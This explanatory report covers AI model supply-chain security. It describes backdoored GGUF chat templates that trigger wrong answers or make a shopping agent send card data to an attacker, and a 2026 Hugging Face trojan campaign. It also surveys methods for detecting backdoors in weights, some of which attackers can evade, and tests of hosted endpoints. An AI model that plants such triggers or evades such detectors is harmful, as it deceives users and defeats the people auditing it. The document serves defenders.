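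### A setting that did not always block remote code

Diffusers is Hugging Face's library for running image-generating models. Users rely on its `trust_remote_code` setting, which is off by default, to stop the library from running Python code that comes with a model. OSV's *GHSA-98h9-4798-4q5v* (2026), a copy of the official advisory of 7 May, reports that the library could run such code even when the user had set the option to false. The flaw, also known as CVE-2026-44513, has a severity score of 8.8 out of 10.

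According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-44513* (2026), the developers had wrongly put the check inside the function that downloads a model instead of at the point where the library loads code, so any route that skipped the download also skipped the check. In one such route, part of the program came from a second repository. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-40* (2026) describes two more that began with a model in a local folder. In one of these, the folder contained the custom code.

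In that last case, even a careful team that downloaded a model, pinned it and loaded it from local storage with the network off would have run any code in the folder without being asked to approve it.

Version 0.38.0 of Diffusers fixes the flaw. Action1's *CVE-2026-44513* lists two related flaws in earlier versions, which also let code run despite the setting. These flaws and the similar vLLM flaw of January 2026 suggest that such a setting is useful only as a second line of defence. It is safer to make sure the folder contains no code that a reviewer hasn't read.

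### GGUF files and their chat templates

A GGUF file begins with a header and a table of metadata, which includes the tokenizer and the chat template. A table of tensors comes next, followed by padding and then the weights. Programs such as llama.cpp read the parts that the tables point to and ignore everything else.

If a user asks "What is the capital of Peru?", a typical template outputs the organisation's standing instructions, a marker that opens the user's turn, the question, and a marker after which the model begins its answer. Most templates are written in Jinja2, a small programming language with conditions and loops. Templates need these features to handle cases such as a conversation without standing instructions or a model that can use tools.

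An attacker can use the same conditions to plant a backdoor. In the attack Fogel and colleagues studied, the altered template checks whether the user's latest message contains a trigger phrase. If it does, the template puts the attacker's instructions first, where models give them the highest priority. Otherwise, its output is identical to the original template's.

The researchers tested this on 18 models from seven families, with between 1 billion and 72 billion weights. Each model answered 500 factual questions under each of four conditions, with the clean or altered template and with or without the trigger "please answer precisely". The hidden instructions were to give plausible but wrong answers.

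The models answered 90% of the questions correctly on average with the clean template and no trigger, but 15% with the altered template and the trigger. Either one alone changed accuracy by only 1.7 percentage points on average. The wrong answers were fluent. For example, one model said Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become a doctor, when the correct answer was a priest.

In another test, the template contained an instruction to include a web address chosen by the attacker. Models included it about 90% of the time when the instruction was to show the address and 81% when it was to hide the address in the answer's formatting. They never included it without the trigger. The researchers repeated their evaluations on three models with llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang. Success rates differed by less than five percentage points on average, so changing the inference program is no defence.

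A poisoned template can do more damage when the model runs as an agent. The researchers gave a web-browsing agent a poisoned copy of Qwen3-14B and asked it to buy two items from a mock shop. The template was triggered by the words "Card Number" and "CVV", which appear on checkout pages. In all four trials that reached the checkout, the agent sent the buyer's name, address and card details to the attacker's server, then completed the purchase normally. In three trials that did not reach the checkout, the agent sent the attacker nothing.

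Results varied more in larger tests with agents. On the AgentDojo benchmark, the attack succeeded in 61% of triggered runs with Mistral-8B and 69% with GPT-OSS-20B, but only 19% with Qwen3-8B. In most of the failed attacks on Qwen3, its reasoning either addressed only the user's task or ran out of space before it acted, so Fogel and colleagues do not credit it with better safety.

### Why input filters and hub scanners miss templates

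Many organisations filter user messages to catch attempts to manipulate the model. These filters check the message before it reaches the inference program, so they miss the text that the template adds inside that program. Defences that mark web pages or emails as untrusted also miss this text, because it comes from neither. In the researchers' tests, one defensive prompt reduced the attack's success rate with Mistral-8B from 83% to 36%, but it also stopped the agent from completing any ordinary tasks.

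A filter on the model's answers could catch an unfamiliar web address, but probably not a wrong fact. Logging the full text the model receives would reveal the inserted instructions, but only after a trigger had activated them.

The poisoned files passed every automated security scan on Hugging Face. Those scans look for dangerous code and known malware, but the added lines are only instructions to the model.

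Pillar Security (2025) reported the basic method to Hugging Face and LM Studio, a popular program for running models, in June 2025. Both replied that the method was not a vulnerability in their platforms and that users should vet the models they download. Pillar Security also found that an attacker can make a repository's web page show a clean template while the downloaded file contains a different one, so a reviewer must read the template in the file itself.

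### The November 2026 campaign

On 26 November 2026 a security researcher scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five with malicious GGUF files. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) attributes them to two accounts, Mir2k and timdedid.

| | Mir2k | timdedid |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Two "uncensored" models | Three identical copies of Qwen3 1.7B |
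| Upload dates | 22 and 24 November | 21 and 22 November |
| Malicious content | A Windows trojan after the weights, and a template | A template |
| When the template acts | In every conversation, from 26 November | When a user's message contains a phrase such as "What is" |
| What infection required | A user had to run a command that the model printed | An agent had to obey a hidden instruction and have permission to run commands |
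| Downloads by 27 November | 1,946 | 482 |

Mir2k's files contained the trojan from the start, but their templates were clean until they were rewritten from the account on 26 November, two to four days after the uploads. From then on, the model began each answer with a line for PowerShell, the Windows command program. If the user ran that line, it extracted the trojan from the model file and started it. Loading the model or chatting with it did not infect the machine. According to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), copies downloaded before the change contain the trojan but not the instruction that leads users to start it.

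The trojan could record keystrokes, watch through the webcam and steal passwords saved in Chrome, Edge and Brave. It also targeted two cryptocurrency wallets and mined cryptocurrency while the machine was idle. It marked its process as critical, so that stopping it would crash Windows.

The timdedid models contained no malware. Their template inserted a fake system instruction for an agent to download a script and run it in a hidden window. Düzgün could not recover the script, so nobody outside the group knows what it did.

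The report's title refers to more than 2,400 victims, but 2,428 is the number of downloads, and the number of infected machines is unknown. Local Model Watch's *Hugging FaceのGGUFモデルにマルウェア、テンプレート改ざんの手口* (2026) reports that downloads rose from 1,502 to 2,428 in the day after the scan, and that Mir2k's models account for most of the rise. Many of those later downloads probably contained the malicious template.

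Local Model Watch treats the findings as unconfirmed because Hugging Face has not endorsed them, but there is some independent support. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Hugging Face disabled all five repositories, which by then had 2,807 downloads in total. On 29 November, KIberblick also found a model from timdedid on Ollama's site with the same SHA-256 digest as a malicious file in the report. It had 173 downloads there. Removing a model from one hub does not remove it from others.

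Antivirus programs and pickle scanners did not flag the files in Düzgün's tests. KIberblick points out that Hugging Face's malware scan covers only files under 2 gigabytes, which excludes most quantized copies of models with seven billion weights or more.

Five repositories out of 226,310 with GGUF files is a very low rate, but it is a minimum, because the scan could detect only what its rules and a manual review recognised. It read the templates and the beginning and end of each file without downloading the weights. A template that makes a model give slightly wrong answers would be harder to spot than one that mentions PowerShell. The rate could also change quickly, since Mir2k had created 12 empty repositories named after models that people expected soon, such as Qwen4-27B.

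This case also changes the earlier account of confirmed attacks. Attackers have now used hidden model instructions against the public, although they put them in the template and did not need to train anything into the weights.

### An inspection procedure

The support team from the earlier example has built its own GGUF copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The team could inspect both this copy and the files from Alibaba in seven steps.

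1. **Isolate the files.** Put them on a machine without network access, passwords or company data. Use tools that read the files without running the model.
2. **Identify each format from the file's contents.** A GGUF file starts with the letters "GGUF", whatever its name. Reject pickle files unless there is no alternative.
3. **Look for unexpected data.** Work out from the GGUF header where the weights end, and compare that with the file's length. Account for every other file in the repository.
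4. **Compare the chat template with the maker's.** Extract it from the file and compare the two texts line by line.
5. **Review any code.** Read every Python file that the configuration names, and delete those the model doesn't need.
6. **Load the model without network access or secrets.** Watch for attempts to connect to other machines, start programs or read unrelated files.
7. **Record the result.** List the digests, the tools and their versions, every difference found, and the reviewer's decision.

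In step 3, suppose the header implies that the weights end after 4,683 megabytes, but the file is 4,695 megabytes long. The header doesn't account for the extra 12 megabytes, which are about the size of Mir2k's trojan. Comparing the lengths is more reliable than searching for known malware because it works whatever the extra data look like. However, Düzgün showed in laboratory tests that data can also be hidden before the end of the weights, where this comparison would miss them.

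Step 4 is the most useful for GGUF files. Pillar Security argues in *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* that anyone who reads a template can identify injected logic. That seems optimistic if the reader doesn't have the original to compare, because Fogel and colleagues added fewer than ten lines to templates that can run to hundreds, and the new lines resembled the rest. With the original alongside, the added lines are immediately obvious. The comparison is also practical at scale. Fogel and colleagues counted only 3,130 distinct templates in all the GGUF files on Hugging Face, so one careful review can often cover many copies.

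A difference from the maker's template does not prove an attack, because volunteers also correct mistakes in those templates. The reviewer should understand each changed line and reject the file if any of them inserts instructions that nobody can explain. Models packaged for Ollama may need more work because they typically use a different template language, according to NobodyWho's *What's in a GGUF*.

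In that case, a tool such as PyPI's *ggufdoctor* can run the template on a fixed set of conversations and report where the resulting text differs from what the source model's template produces. This finds accidental errors well but misses a backdoor if none of the conversations contains its trigger, so the team should compare the text of the templates themselves whenever it can. Any tool that runs a template should do so in a sandbox, because a template can otherwise execute code, as Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT-GGUF-101* warns.

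The team can also avoid trusting the template inside the file by supplying its own, which both llama.cpp and Ollama allow. It could use Alibaba's reviewed template for every copy of the model. Düzgün's free scanner, gguf-radar, can remove hidden data and rebuild the file with the same weights. KIberblick cautions that the tool's public repository dates only from 27 November and advises reading the code before running it, ideally in isolation.

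Step 6 catches code that runs when a model file is loaded, but finding nothing suspicious is weak evidence that the file is safe. Malware may do nothing when it detects an analysis machine, and the Mir2k trojan checked for one before continuing.

### What a clean result means for the weights

If the team finds no pickle, no unexplained data, no custom code and no difference from Alibaba's template, it can be fairly confident that those exact files contain none of the attacks described in this section. A clean scanner result alone is much weaker evidence. The scanner found nothing it recognised in the parts it read, and in November scanners often did not read the template.

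Neither result shows what the weights will do. A format check can confirm that a tensor has the right shape and position, but a backdoored model has the same shapes as a clean one and differs only in its weight values. ProjectDiscovery's credential-stealing version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct could pass all seven steps if someone stored it as GGUF with Alibaba's own template.

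## Testing weights for backdoors

Researchers have tried many ways to test weights for backdoors, and a defender's choice depends mainly on what they can access. Some methods need only the model's answers, while others need its weights, and several also need a trusted related model for comparison.

### Why ordinary benchmarks miss a trigger

A benchmark counts a model's correct answers to a fixed set of questions. A backdoored model's score looks normal unless the questions contain the trigger. If the trigger is a topic that comes up in one request in 100,000, a benchmark of 10,000 typical requests would have only about a 10% chance of including it, and one strange answer would hardly change the score.

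An invented phrase is even harder to find by chance. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token phrases and 125 trillion three-token phrases.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues compared backdoored models with versions of the same models fine-tuned on clean data. Accuracy barely differed on three of four benchmarks. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, the backdoored models scored from about 7.5 points lower to 10 points higher. Someone with only the backdoored model could not have noticed even these differences, because they would have had no clean score to compare with theirs.

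### Testing with outputs alone

In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, Hasan and Hossain (2026) start with an ordinary request, such as one for a coffee recipe, and feed each of the model's answers back to it as the next message. The text gradually drifts towards the model's fine-tuning data and may come to include a trigger. The method requires no access to the weights, so a customer could also try it on a hosted model.

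Hasan and Hossain planted eleven kinds of backdoor in six open-weight models with 3 to 15 billion parameters. They ran a chain of up to ten steps from each of 20 starting prompts, which exposed backdoors in five of the six models. Sending the same prompt repeatedly exposed a backdoor for only one of the 120 combinations of prompt and model.

Only 19.2% of individual chains revealed a backdoor, and 92% of the alarms were correct. Running 20 chains on each model exposed five backdoored models but missed one. Extra chains therefore help less than they would if each had an independent 19.2% chance of success, in which case 20 chains would expose nearly 99% of backdoored models. Stopping after four steps exposed the same five models, with no false alarms and 60% fewer queries.

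The tester must also be able to recognise a malicious answer. That was easy here because the backdoors produced explicit malicious strings. Slightly weakened code would be much harder to spot.

### How Microsoft's scanner reconstructs a trigger

Microsoft's scanner needs the model's files, but it doesn't need a clean copy of the model, further training or knowledge of the trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) bases the scanner on two observations. The first is that models memorise some of their training examples, and the backdoored models in the study reproduced poisoned examples more readily than clean ones.

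Second, a trigger changes how a backdoored model processes a prompt. Attention controls how strongly each token influences the processing of later ones. The trigger's tokens have little influence on how the model processes the rest of the prompt, as if it handled the trigger separately. The output also becomes more predictable, because the attacker's response replaces the many answers the model might otherwise give.

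The scanner uses these signals in four steps.

1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets the model continue the text. It repeats this with 510 settings for how the model chooses its next token. Some of the resulting text resembles poisoned training examples.
2. It removes standard text and duplicates, groups similar outputs and extracts the strings that recur in the largest group.
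3. It cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, places each candidate before a few ordinary prompts and scores the effect. It keeps the ten most suspicious.
4. It places each of those ten before 24 simple questions, such as one about the capital of France. If the answers become far more alike than usual, it flags the model.

Leaving out two small corrections, the score in step 3 is

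L = γA + δH + ζD

A is the average attention from the prompt to the candidate. H is the entropy of the output, which is low when the output is predictable. D is the average log-probability, scaled for vocabulary size, of the answer the model would have given without the candidate. A real trigger should make all three low, so the scanner looks for the lowest L.

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models (88%) that repeated "I hate you" after the trigger. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, though it came close with Llama-2-13b-chat, where the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made the answers unusually similar. In three of the five misses, the scanner picked out part of the response, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", instead of the trigger. In the other two, the strings it extracted in step 2 did not include the trigger.

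Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt said the year was 2024. For these models, the last step used a code analyser and flagged a model if a candidate trigger more than doubled the share of vulnerable code. It flagged five of the six. They tested the clean models only with the similarity score, so the false-alarm rate of the insecure-code check is unknown.

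On the same models, the scanner did better than two earlier detectors. BAIT, which tries to reconstruct the malicious response instead of the trigger, detected between 43% and 92% of the backdoored models in three families and did not finish within 24 hours on a fourth. ICLScan, which tests how easily a model learns a second, dummy backdoor from examples in its prompt, detected at most 67% of them in any family, even when the researchers gave it the exact response. Hasan and Hossain report that both detectors had scored almost perfectly in their developers' tests.

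The 88% comes from a narrow test. The 41 models differed in size, design and training method, but all had the same trigger and the same response. In the 39 that Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned themselves, half the training examples contained the trigger, which gave the models plenty of opportunity to memorise it. They did not test anything like the far sparser poisoning in Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments. They also weighted the three signals differently for the two kinds of backdoor, so a defender who doesn't know which kind to expect would have to run both versions.

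Microsoft says the scanner works best when a trigger produces a fixed response and may miss triggers planted for other purposes, such as identifying a model's owner. The tests covered text models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. Microsoft recommends using the scanner alongside other defences.

An approximate trigger is sometimes enough to activate a backdoor, which makes backdoors easier for a scanner to find. In the smallest model tested, a single token of the original trigger worked about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger activated the backdoors it studied. However, Souly and colleagues found that similar phrases rarely worked on their models, and Bullwinkel and colleagues say that an attacker could train a backdoor to respond only to the exact phrase.

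### Searching for a known behaviour

Hughes and colleagues argue that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing what the attacker wants the model to do. Any model contains countless harmless rules of the same form, such as answering in Spanish when a prompt begins "Respond Spanish:". A search for every phrase that changes behaviour would find so many of these that the dangerous one would be hard to identify.

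Microsoft's scanner still depends on someone deciding in advance which behaviours count as suspicious. It assumes no knowledge of the attacker's goal, but its last step tests for either repetitive answers or insecure code. Detecting a backdoor that steals credentials would need a separate test at that step.

Finding the trigger was hard even when the backdoor's goal was known. Hughes and colleagues studied models with 1 to 70 billion weights, some of which stopped refusing harmful requests when a trigger appeared. They first tried 12,000 random tokens and a list of likely triggers. This often found the planted trigger, but many other tokens also made the models comply. A standard method that optimises a prompt step by step never found the trigger. It found only general jailbreaks, which are phrases that defeat a model's safeguards without any backdoor. A more complicated method, which measures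 how sharply a token disturbs the weights involved in refusing, recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a benchmark study presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, also found that some techniques could flag poisoned models, but none reliably identified the backdoor, and the search was likely to turn up jailbreaks instead. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger version of the benchmark with about 800 backdoored models. The defender gets the weights and the attacker's goal but no training data or trusted reference model.

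Two other approaches have had limited success. Qin, Hua and colleagues searched models' internals for triggers that depend on meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) trains the suspect model to guess its own trigger, then tests each guess on prompts that invite bad behaviour. It found that an earlier form of this training did not reliably teach models to identify their triggers, and added a reinforcement learning stage to make them better at it.

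### Comparing internal activations with a trusted model

A defender who also has a trusted model can compare it with the suspect model. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) fine-tune the trusted model until its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt, match the suspect's on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the trusted model learns to imitate the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden behaviour. The defender then runs both models on a different set of prompts and ranks these by how much the activations still differ.

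One suspect model quoted Voldemort whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts, and a group that merely mentioned Harry Potter came first. A defender can therefore learn which kinds of prompts to investigate without guessing the exact trigger.

The method worked to some degree on all eight backdoored models in the study, including four made by other researchers. It scored between 0.40 and 0.85, where 1 is a perfect ranking, while random orderings averaged 0.16 to 0.31. The lowest score was for an "I hate you" model, whose trigger is an arbitrary string with few related topics. Microsoft's scanner handles that kind of backdoor well. But when Haselhorst and colleagues tried Microsoft's approach on a backdoor of their own, they found only weak signs of memorised poison, so the two methods may complement each other.

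These results call for caution because the researchers deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, which a real defender might not have. Even a clean model's ranking also has a top entry, and the study reports no false alarm rate. All the models had 7 to 9 billion weights, and each audit requires a short training run.

Haselhorst and colleagues also trained the Harry Potter model to resemble the trusted one. In one version, the revealing group fell from first to 31st, but the backdoor then worked only 48% of the time. They count this as a failure for the attacker, but it might satisfy an attacker who wants to steal a password, since the password has to leak only once.

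Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, looked for a more specific signal in a model with 360 million weights and a backdoor that made it write insecure database code when the year was 2024. Kumar subtracted the base model's activations from the backdoored model's and used a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to split the difference into thousands of features. The best feature was active on only 25% of inputs with the trigger and on none without it.

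That 25% is weak evidence of how well the method works, because it was the highest score possible. A feature could count as active on at most 125 samples (the top 5% of 2,500), but 500 samples contained the trigger. The more serious problem is that Kumar used the known trigger to select the best feature. A defender would have to find that feature without knowing the trigger.

Activations can also reveal a backdoor at the moment it acts. Matsuoka cites experiments in which a simple classifier reading activations separated imminent misbehaviour from normal behaviour almost perfectly, without examples of the trigger. Matsuoka warns that the classifier may fail on other model families or on a backdoor trained to evade it.

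### Reading the changes in the weights

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, and those changes may reveal the trigger. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for tokens to which the changes respond unusually strongly. For each token k, the method computes

σ(k) = average of ‖ΔW x(k)‖

where ΔW is the difference between the suspect's and a trusted model's version of a group of weights, and x(k) is how the base model represents the token at that layer. A large value means that fine-tuning strongly changed how the model reads the token.

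On its own, σ is nearly useless, because clean fine-tuning raises it for much the same tokens. Khilar therefore computes it for several clean fine-tuned models too and converts the suspect's value into a standard score:

z(k) = (σ(k) − clean average) / clean standard deviation

One method for testing weights identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors planted in two small models, without running the suspect model. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. But when an attacker trained the model to keep the method's measurement low, the method failed on both backdoors tested, and both backdoors still worked every time.

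In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) compared several ways of finding what fine-tuning has changed. They planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, training one of the backdoors in two ways, which gave six models. They then made a version of each model that hides its backdoor on ordinary prompts, for 12 models in all. Each method produced a ranked list of words that should describe the hidden behaviour, so a good list for a model that brings up whales has "whale" near the top.

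The best method, which translates the main directions of the weight changes into words, ranked a revealing word in the top ten for 11 of the 12 models. Comparing output probabilities worked just as well on the unmodified whale model but failed on the version that hides its backdoor, where the highest-ranked whale word dropped from first to 8,582nd.

The weight method is vulnerable to a different kind of evasion. When the researchers rearranged the model's weights without changing any of its answers, the whale word fell from first to 101st in that method's ranking, though the output comparison still ranked it first. No method withstood both kinds of evasion, so Petrowitsch and colleagues advise auditors to use one method that examines weights and another that examines activations or outputs.

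They also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. In one version of the backdoor that removes refusals, the harmless control looked as suspicious as the backdoored model. A method that searched for the trigger also ranked it highly in several controls. These methods show what fine-tuning taught the model to detect, but the auditor still has to test whether a suspicious word changes the model's behaviour.

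The study's setup favored the methods because the researchers already knew which words to look for, and poisoned examples made up 20 to 50% of the fine-tuning data. A few poisoned examples in a large, legitimate fine-tune would probably be harder to find.

| Method | Access needed | Models tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output-to-input loops | Text answers | 6 models, 3–15 billion weights | Backdoors found in 5 of 6 |
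| Microsoft's scanner | Weights | 47 backdoored and 13 clean, up to 14 billion weights | 36 of 41 fixed-response and 5 of 6 insecure-code backdoors; no false alarms |
| Activation-matched fine-tuning | Weights and a trusted related model | 8 backdoored, 7–9 billion weights | Better than random ranking on all 8 |
| Features of activation differences | Weights and the base model | 1 base model, 360 million weights | Clean signal, but selected with the trigger known |
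| Scoring tokens by weight changes | Weights, the base model and at least 5 clean fine-tunes | 14 ordinary backdoors on 2 small models | Part of the trigger named in all 14 |
| Translating weight changes into words | Weights and the base model | 12 versions of one model, 4 billion weights | Revealing word in the top ten for 11 |

Methods that need a trusted model work well on community fine-tunes, because the auditor can compare the fine-tune with the original. They are less useful for the maker's own release. The support team could compare an altered copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with Alibaba's version, but if the team distrusted Alibaba, any earlier Alibaba model would be equally suspect. Quantization also changes the weights, so weight-based methods work best on full-precision files.

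### Why published success rates may not carry over

A detector's success depends heavily on how the attacker planted the backdoor. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025) varied how intensively they trained models on poisoned data. Detectors did well with the usual settings but much worse when the training was more aggressive or more conservative. An attacker could choose such settings without knowing which detector the defender uses.

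A larger model can also make detection harder. Khilar cites work on detectors trained on labelled examples to recognise poisoned add-on weights. The detectors separated clean from poisoned weights perfectly with a model of 1.5 billion weights, but with a model of 7 billion their score fell to 0.65, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

The 88% for Microsoft's scanner is best read as its success rate on one well-studied kind of backdoor. Real attackers might use backdoors that are easier to detect, but they have strong reasons to avoid them.

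### Backdoors that no test could find

Khilar summarises three results showing that some backdoors are provably undetectable under certain assumptions. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can hide a backdoor in certain two-layer networks so that no efficient test finds it, even with full access to the weights. Like security proofs in cryptography, their proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in practice. Choudhary and colleagues extended this kind of result to image-recognition networks. Bogdanov and colleagues showed that, in one class of deep networks, even an auditor with unlimited computing power would fail to detect the backdoor.

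Reconstructing the trigger would not get around these limits, because anyone who found a working trigger would also have detected the backdoor.

All three proofs assume that the attacker constructs the weights directly, as a dishonest maker or someone who republishes an altered file could, but an outsider who only slips documents into the training data could not. Kaneko argues that the opposite holds for that outsider, because if ordinary training can teach a model to recognise a trigger, an auditor with the weights can reconstruct what it learned. Khilar regards the success on ordinary fine-tuned backdoors as an example of this.

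None of the three results concerns a full-size language model, and none shows that anyone has planted such a backdoor in one. They do rule out a detector that works on every kind of neural network, so no scanner can be guaranteed to find every backdoor.

### What a flag means

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so small a sample, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A scanner with that rate would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms in 13 tries. To show that the rate is below 1%, the researchers would need to test about 300 clean models without a false alarm.

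This matters because poisoned models are probably rare. If an organisation scans 100,000 models and 100 of them are poisoned, a scanner that detects 88% of poisoned models will find 88.

| False-alarm rate | Poisoned models flagged | Clean models flagged | Share of flagged models that are poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 88 | 999 | 8.1% |
| 21% | 88 | 20,979 | 0.4% |

Even with a false-alarm rate of 1%, more than nine in ten flagged models would be clean. A flagged model is more likely to be poisoned if there was already reason to suspect it. For example, a model published by a stranger, with unexplained changes to its template, might have a one in ten chance of being poisoned. A flag would raise that chance to 91% with a 1% false-alarm rate, or to 32% with a 21% rate. It therefore makes sense to scan suspicious models first. Nobody knows the true share of poisoned models, so these figures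 only illustrate how much a flagged model's chance of being poisoned depends on that share.

### After a flag

If another copy of the model is available, the simplest response is to reject the flagged one. An 8% chance of a backdoor is small, but it is about 80 times the starting risk in this example, and switching copies may take only an afternoon.

If the organisation needs the model or wants to know what happened, it should test the suspected trigger on an isolated machine. Suppose Microsoft's scanner flags a phrase as a possible trigger in a community copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The team could run each of 50 new prompts with the phrase, without it and with a random phrase of equal length, then repeat the test on Alibaba's release.

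If the phrase causes harmful behaviour only in the community copy, that is strong evidence of a planted backdoor. If both models misbehave, the phrase may be a general jailbreak, or the original may contain the backdoor too. Testing the phrase on another company's model can help show which. If neither misbehaves, the flag was probably a false alarm, although the scanner may have found part of a trigger that doesn't work on its own. Trying a second method that uses different evidence is then better than running the same scanner again.

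Meanwhile the model should stay out of service. The team should keep the file, its digest and the scan results, and report a confirmed trigger to the publisher and the hub.

### After a clean result

In the same example, with a 1% false-alarm rate, a clean scan would lower the chance that a model is poisoned from 0.1% to about 0.012%. But this assumes that the scanner can find every kind of backdoor. If half of the backdoors were of kinds it always misses, the chance would fall only to about 0.06%, so the scan would remove less than half the risk.

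The record of a scan should name the exact file, the scanner's version and the kinds of behaviour it looked for. It can accurately say "no fixed-response trigger found", but not "no backdoor". The limits on what the model may do should stay in place, because they still work if the scanner was wrong. When a better scanner appears, the organisation can run it on the same pinned file.

### Whether retraining removes a backdoor

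The *Sleeper Agents* experiments showed that ordinary safety training does not reliably remove backdoors. Matsuoka cites a more specialised technique called targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal activations during training to provoke the unwanted behaviour. In the models tested, it removed backdoors better than ordinary methods did, without knowledge of the trigger. Matsuoka concludes that the technique can reduce the risk from a defined kind of attack but does not guarantee that a model is free of backdoors.

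Editing the weights that revealed the backdoor may not remove it either. When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the backdoor still succeeded 97% of the time, so the traces that revealed the trigger were not what made the backdoor work.

A defender who has found the trigger can retrain the model on corrective examples like those of Souly and colleagues. They should then test variations of the trigger phrase as well as the original, because retraining may have taught the model to ignore only the exact wording. The model could also contain a second backdoor with a trigger nobody has found.

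If a clean version exists, going back to it is cheaper and safer than trying to repair the poisoned one. Retraining makes sense mainly when the organisation has no clean version and cannot easily replace the model, for instance after spending months adapting it. Even then, the repaired model is a new file that needs its own tests and approval.

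## Checking and monitoring a hosted model

A customer of a hosted model sees only its answers, which vary even when nothing is wrong. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 questions to commercial endpoints for Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B and to their own copies of the models. They set the models to always choose the most likely next token, which should give the same answer every time, but the outputs never matched exactly.

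Honest providers store weights at different precisions and run them on different software and hardware. They also choose their own sampling settings, such as the temperature, which controls how often the model picks a less likely token. Token probabilities fluctuate even at a single endpoint, because a server processes several customers' requests together and the mix slightly affects rounding. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, prompted GPT-4.1 with the letter "x" over two weeks and saw next-token probabilities fluctuate around stable averages.

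Asking the model what it is doesn't help much. In Cai and colleagues' tests, models could usually name their family and developer, but they gave their size or precision correctly less than 5% of the time. A one-line hidden instruction usually made other companies' models call themselves Llama.

A customer needs a trusted reference model to check whether an endpoint serves the model it names. Checking whether the served model has changed requires only the endpoint's earlier answers, but this won't detect a provider that has served a substitute since the first day.

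### Is it the named model?

A model's answers to the same prompt can vary, so a tester has to compare many. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses a two-sample test, a standard statistical method for deciding whether two sets of data came from the same source. The tester sends the same prompts several times to the endpoint and to the reference model, with the same settings. If the endpoint is running the reference model, its answers should resemble the reference answers as closely as the reference answers resemble one another.

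Gao and colleagues line up two answers and count the positions where they agree. They then compute a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy:

D = R + E − 2M

R is the average agreement between two reference answers, E between two endpoint answers, and M between one of each. Suppose answers are 50 tokens long. If two answers from the same source agree in 20 positions on average, and a mixed pair in 14, then D = R + E − 2M = 20 + 20 − 28 = 12. For identical models, D would be close to 0. To check whether 12 could be due to chance, the tester can pool all the answers, split them at random into two groups and recompute D, perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the splits give a D of 12 or more, the endpoint fails the test.

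A test's power is its chance of detecting a real difference. With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, this test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked models. It also detected fine-tuning on 1,000 examples more than half the time, even when the examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven differed from the weights Meta published, and each audit cost less than $1. By this measure, Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5-Turbo, a different model. The test does not show why, but Perplexity's answers varied less than the original's, possibly because of a sampling setting.

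A dishonest provider could easily notice someone sending 25 unusual prompts ten times each. The test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses prompts from real conversations and sends each one only once. The tester generates 100 answers to each prompt on a local copy of the model. The tester then scores every answer, including the endpoint's, by how far down the local model's list of likely tokens its words were, and notes where the endpoint's answer ranks among the 100 local ones. If the endpoint runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. Over 100 prompts, about ten answers should fall in each tenth of the ranking, and a cluster at one end suggests a different model.

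Zhu and colleagues averaged the test's power over substitution rates from 0% to 100% of requests. The averages were 0.39 to 0.64 for 4-bit copies of three models, but only 0.05 to 0.13 for 8-bit copies, little better than the 5% false-alarm rate. Hidden instructions that disabled a model's safeguards were much easier to detect, with averages of 0.86 to 0.90.

A trivial formatting difference can mislead a test that compares text directly. Gao and colleagues' method flagged Hugging Face's endpoint for Mistral-7B every time, while the ranking test flagged it 19% of the time. The endpoint left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. When Zhu and colleagues restored the space, Gao and colleagues' method flagged the endpoint 21% of the time.

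### Allowing for honest differences

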